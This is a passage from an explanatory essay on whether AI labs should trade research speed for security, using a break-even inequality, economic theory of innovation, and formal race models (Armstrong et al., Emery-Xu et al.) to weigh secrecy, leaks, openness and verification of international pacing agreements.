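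### When security is worth the time

A simple inequality shows how the answer depends on the numbers people disagree about. It is an illustration, not an estimate. Security protects a lead when

t × T < p × G

where t is the share of its research speed that the leader loses, T is how many months the loss lasts, p is how much the security reduces the probability of a theft, and G is how many months a thief would gain.

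Suppose security slows a lab by 10% for two years, and a theft would bring the thief six months closer to the lab. The lab loses 0.1 × 24 = 2.4 months of progress. To make up for that on average, the security must reduce the probability of theft by at least 40 percentage points, since 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. A 30-point reduction would save only 1.8 months, while a 50-point reduction would save 3.0.

The next table gives the reduction in the probability of theft that a lab would need to break even over two years.

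| Speed lost | Cost in months | Theft worth 3 months | Theft worth 6 months | Theft worth 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5 | 16 points | 8 points | 4 points |
| 10% | 2.4 | 80 points | 40 points | 20 points |
| 25% | 6.0 | Impossible | 100 points | 50 points |

Security measures that burden a lab only slightly are worth taking on almost any assumptions, which supports RAND's view of the first two security levels. Measures that slow a lab by a quarter make sense only if a theft is both likely and very valuable to the thief. Stealing a technique that doubles efficiency would save a well-funded competitor three to five months, so protecting one such technique would hardly justify that slowdown. Protecting many techniques at once might justify it, as might protecting the weights of a model far ahead of anything the thief could build.

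Anthropic's six weeks amount to a delay of at most 1.4 months. If a theft would give the thief six months, the new protection has to reduce the probability of theft by 23 percentage points to justify the delay, or by 12 points if the theft would give the thief a year. That seems achievable for a company that has just found 18,000 security problems, but nobody outside the company knows how likely a theft was before or after the work. No known theft from an AI company has included the weights of a leading model.

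The inequality leaves out several things that favour more security:

- Repeated theft. A spy who stays in place for two years can pass on one insight after another, so G could be much larger than the value of any single theft.
- Dependent followers. If a follower learns much of what it knows from the leader's products, it slows down when the leader does, and the leader loses less of its lead than t × T.
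- Dangerous uses. A thief with the weights can remove a model's safeguards. That would be harmful even if the theft saved no time in the race.
- Containment. Some of the same measures also keep a lab's own models under control.

Other omissions make the trade-off look more favorable to security than it is. Good researchers may leave a lab that restricts their travel and their conversations with colleagues. A lab might also lose most of its speed in the first months, while people learn the new rules, and that loss would matter more if research was accelerating at the time. The months a thief saves by stealing a lab's work also matter little if the thief lacks the chips to use it.

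The calculation also leaves out competitors other than the thief. A lab that gives up 2.4 months to keep its secrets from China also loses that time to any American rival that doesn't adopt similar rules, and Amodei says those rivals are often only a few months away.

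## How secrecy and leaks change the incentives to race

Competitors respond when a lab tightens its security, which the calculation in the previous section left out. A company may invest less if it expects rivals to steal the results, and a team that learns a rival is close behind may take more risks to stay ahead. So far, leaks don't seem to have discouraged investment in AI. Whether secrecy makes a race safer depends on what the competitors hide. If they hide everything, they would find it hard to agree to slow down.

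### Whether theft discourages investment

Economists have long argued that weak protection slows a whole field down, in three steps:

1. Companies pay for research because they expect to profit from the results.
2. The sooner rivals can take the results, the smaller that profit is.
3. Companies therefore do less research where theft is easy, and the field advances more slowly.

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, described research as producing information, which costs a lot to produce and very little to copy. Using information productively reveals part of it, and staff spread it when they change employers. The law can't fully protect it either. Suppose expensive tests show that a metal resists heat. Everyone who later uses the metal for that reason benefits from the tests, and so does an inventor who goes on to test similar metals. No patent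 could make all of them pay. Arrow concluded that private companies underinvest in research, especially basic research, which is useful mainly for doing more research.

Michael Spence made a related argument in 1984, and the economist Marco Ceccagnoli later tested a model of it using a 1994 survey of American industrial research. He found that imitation by innovative rivals discourages a firm's research, but the effect is weaker when more of the firm's rivals don't innovate. The leading AI developers all do their own research, so on this evidence imitation should discourage their research quite strongly.

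But Arrow also gave two reasons to doubt the third step. One is that research builds on earlier research, so a firm that keeps its results secret makes everyone else's work less efficient. The other is that a protected monopolist has less to gain from an invention than an outside inventor does. If a monopolist earns $60 million a year and a new process would raise this to $100 million, it gains only $40 million from the invention. An outside inventor who licensed the same process to a competitive industry could earn the full $100 million. Like the monopolist, an AI company that nobody could copy could keep earning money from its existing model for a while. If its methods leak, it has to keep improving to stay ahead. Arrow did allow that a monopolist might find it easier to profit from an invention, which would give it more reason to invent.

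Some people worry about security because it encourages investment. *Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would gain a commercial or military advantage by training one, and only philanthropists would pay for it. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build human-level AI could dominate all the others, so everyone would have a huge incentive to race. Each improvement in security would move the world a little closer to the second extreme.

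The post's writer noticed that this reasoning doesn't fit the facts well. Governments could almost certainly steal models from the leading companies, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion to build human-level AI. Investment has since grown to hundreds of billions of dollars a year, even though followers have stayed only months behind the leaders.

A made-up example shows how even a short lead can justify the cost of a model. A company spends $2 billion on a model that stays useful for 12 months. It earns $400 million a month until a rival matches the model and $100 million a month after that. With a six-month lead, it earns $3 billion. With a three-month lead, it earns $2.1 billion, which still covers the cost. The company loses money only if its lead is shorter than about 2.7 months. Theft could therefore shorten leads considerably before companies stopped investing. The example also supports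 part of the post's argument, because a 12-month lead would bring in $4.8 billion and make winning much more attractive.

A company whose model is stolen may also lose few customers. An intelligence agency that steals a model can't openly sell it in the United States, and serving millions of users takes a lot of chips. Bostrom pointed out that a firm can profit from an idea anyone may copy if the firm owns something that the idea makes more valuable. A mining company, for example, gains from a new technique that opens up its ore deposits, even if its competitors use the technique too. Better algorithms similarly raise the value of the enormous data centres that AI companies own or rent.

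The spending is good evidence that investors will pay for work others can steal. It's weaker evidence that theft doesn't reduce investment, since nobody knows how much they would have paid if the labs had been secure. The studies of non-competes suggest that even if better protection does raise spending, the field may not advance faster.

### Knowing where rivals stand

A leak can reveal how much progress a competitor has made without revealing its methods. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies how this kind of knowledge affects a hypothetical race in which several teams try to build the first very powerful AI and each can go faster by neglecting safety.

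Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins the race. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

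Take two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2. Team A has a capability of 1.6 and team B has 1.4. If each team knows only its own capability, its best choice is

s = c ÷ (1 + e)

so A chooses a safety level of 0.8 and B chooses 0.7. A wins by 0.8 to 0.7, with a 20% risk of disaster.

If the teams also know each other's capability, A has to be less careful. B would abandon all precautions if that let it win, and would then score 1.4. To keep B from overtaking it, A has to cut its safety to 0.2, which also gives it a score of 1.4. The risk of disaster rises to 80%. In general, the leader's safety level is the gap in capability divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

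If B is instead far behind, with a capability of 0.4, A still chooses 0.8 and runs a 20% risk when it knows only its own capability. If A also knows B's capability, it can take every precaution, because B couldn't win even by taking none. Knowing where rivals stand therefore makes a race more dangerous when it is close and safer when one side is far ahead.

The overall effect depends on how often races are close. The table gives the average risk of disaster when two teams race, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. A larger μ means that skill matters more relative to cutting corners.

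| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The risk is always lowest when developers know no one's capability, including their own. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to that state, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. That is much less true now that developers compare their models on the same tests. When developers know their own capability, also knowing the rival's never reduces the risk if enmity is at its maximum. If enmity is half as great, it reduces the risk when μ is below about 1.7.

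Stealing methods has a different effect from stealing news because it changes capabilities. If theft raised team B's capability from 0.4 to 1.4 and both teams knew it, the risk of disaster would increase from zero to 80%.

### When the better team can lose

In this model the team with the higher score always wins, which is unrealistic for research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their version,

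probability that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × A's lead))

where A's lead is the difference between the two scores and m measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.2, A wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20.

This changes the conclusion about whether knowing a rival's capability makes the race more dangerous. In the main illustration, with e = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, knowing the rival's capability is more dangerous than knowing only one's own if m is above about 6, and safer if m is below that. When luck decides much of the outcome, a team gains little by cutting corners, so close rivals who can see each other's capability both become more careful. Teams that can't see each other's capability adjust less, and a weak team that fears it is behind keeps taking risks.

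The value of m for AI is hard to estimate. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low in new fields and high when the goal is near or the technology is well understood. It may be high for AI because the benefits of more computing power are fairly predictable, though surprises such as reasoning models suggest a lower value. Both models of the race also assume a single finish and one winner. So far, the lead among AI companies has kept changing, and rivals have matched each new capability within months. If no single advance turns out to be decisive, companies have less reason to take the extreme risks they take in these models.

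The historical evidence is also mixed. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast two American reactions to the Soviet Union. President Eisenhower gave the speed of the American satellite programme a low priority until the Soviets launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. He then made it urgent, and the first American satellite followed four months later. This fits the prediction that rivals race harder when they can see that they are close.

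Their other case is the missile race of the same years, in which the Soviet Union was far behind but hid it. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out long-range missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were well ahead. The United States quickly built up its own missiles, then discovered in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that honest disclosure might have prevented the race.

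This is doubtful because the United States went from 40 missiles to more than 1,000 by 1965, after it had learned the truth. The case was also a competition over the number of missiles, and Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves say that such competitions work differently from races to invent something new.

The atomic bomb is a better example of secrecy causing a race. The Americans didn't know how little progress Germany had made, and fear of a German bomb was one of the main reasons for their project. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

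### Openness and a lead worth having

Bostrom argues that openness could leave a careful leader too little time to make its AI safe. If every developer can use the same algorithms and code, only computing power and data separate them, so more developers end up close to the front. Suppose that making a very powerful AI safe takes six months of extra work. A leader nine months ahead can do that work and still be first, but one only two months ahead would finish four months after a rival that skipped it. The same problem arises if the safe version of a system runs much more slowly than the unsafe one. The more developers there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. By comparison, Bostrom expected publishing existing code to bring little immediate gain, because so much was already public.

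The argument holds only if the leader uses its lead to be cautious, which leaders don't always do. According to Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner whom Emery-Xu and colleagues cite, the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. A short lead can still leave room for some caution, as Anthropic's six-week delay shows, though a six-month delay would have been a much harder decision.

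A long lead can also make the follower more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues report from related work that a wider gap raises the risk when the rivals are bitter enemies. A country that expects to lose everything to the leader has little reason to wait until its own system is safe. But in the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up.

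Openness has advantages for safety as well. Bostrom thought safety research might gain more from outside criticism than other research does, because people get less objective feedback on whether their system is safe than on whether it works, and so fool themselves about safety more easily. Developers who expect to share in a rival's success also have less reason to hurry. That expectation reduces the enmity between teams, and in the table above, halving the enmity between two teams cuts the average risk from 42% to 23% when μ = 2 and both capabilities are known. But a promise to share reduces enmity only if the rival believes it, and a company that plans to close its research when the stakes rise can't credibly promise much.

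These effects depend on what a developer is open about, so Bostrom considered each type of information separately. He favoured sharing safety methods and being open about goals and plans. Sharing science and code does little harm while very powerful AI is still far off, since the information would spread before the final stage of development anyway, but sharing becomes more dangerous as that stage approaches. He was least sure about openness about capabilities, which helps governments prepare but may also make competitors race harder.

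By this reasoning, publishing the detailed methods behind the best models is more dangerous now than it was in 2017. It probably reduces the leaders' freedom to pause less than Bostrom feared, because computing power is still so unequal. Publishing matters most between the large American companies, which have similar numbers of chips.

### Slowing down when nobody can check

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worried that AI systems would soon do all the research needed to build better AI systems. The think tank IFP found the term "pacing" vague and suggested deciding in advance which kinds of automated research are too dangerous above some threshold. A company that crossed the threshold would then move staff and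 computing power to other work, such as safety research or new uses for existing models.

An agreement between countries to stop some AI research would require each to check what the other is doing. Suppose the United States and China make such an agreement, but China secretly continues at its normal speed and the United States takes three months to find out. If the United States was seven months ahead when it stopped, it still leads by four months. If it was only two months ahead, it is now a month behind. A leader can therefore risk slowing down if its lead is longer than the time it needs to detect cheating. Security that preserves the lead can make an agreement easier for the leader to accept.

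The follower has no such margin. If the leader cheats, the follower falls further behind, so it has more reason to insist on inspections. The leader has more secrets to lose by allowing them. Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy about capabilities, which reduces risk in some versions of their model, can also destroy the trust that an agreement needs.

Counting chips would be the easiest check, since large data centres are hard to hide, but it wouldn't detect better algorithms. Two countries that froze their computing power could still use such algorithms to improve their models, and neither would know how fast the other's models were improving. IFP's version of pacing is even harder to verify, because a data centre may look much the same from outside whether it is serving customers or running automated research. Inspectors who checked the code might see the techniques the company wants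 to protect.

To develop technology that could solve this problem, IFP proposes an American consortium of government and industry that would build prototypes, test hardware and plan a data centre whose activities outsiders could fully verify. It also wants American intelligence agencies to find ways to monitor foreign computing without the other country's cooperation, and the government to start preparing verification measures with China. Spying would then help support an agreement. But governments don't always believe their spies, as the Soviet leaders' response to the first reports of the atomic bomb shows.

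The same IFP report recommends better protection for model weights, tougher measures against distillation and tighter controls on chips. These measures are compatible with verification if they hide how a model works but not how much computing a company uses or for what purpose. But chip controls meant to lengthen the American lead may make China less willing to trust the United States, and the longer that lead gets, the more China would lose if the Americans cheated.

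*The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both sides can have reason to keep such a pact even if no one enforces it. But when the rewards for being ahead are high, whether they can avoid a race depends on the size of the gap between them. Good security helps because the follower gains nothing from being offered a discovery it has already stolen.

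Inspections could still make a close race worse if each side learned from them exactly how advanced the other was. An agreement could reduce this danger by having inspectors report only whether each country was keeping to the limits. Both governments would then have to trust the inspectors with information that their companies now keep even from most employees.
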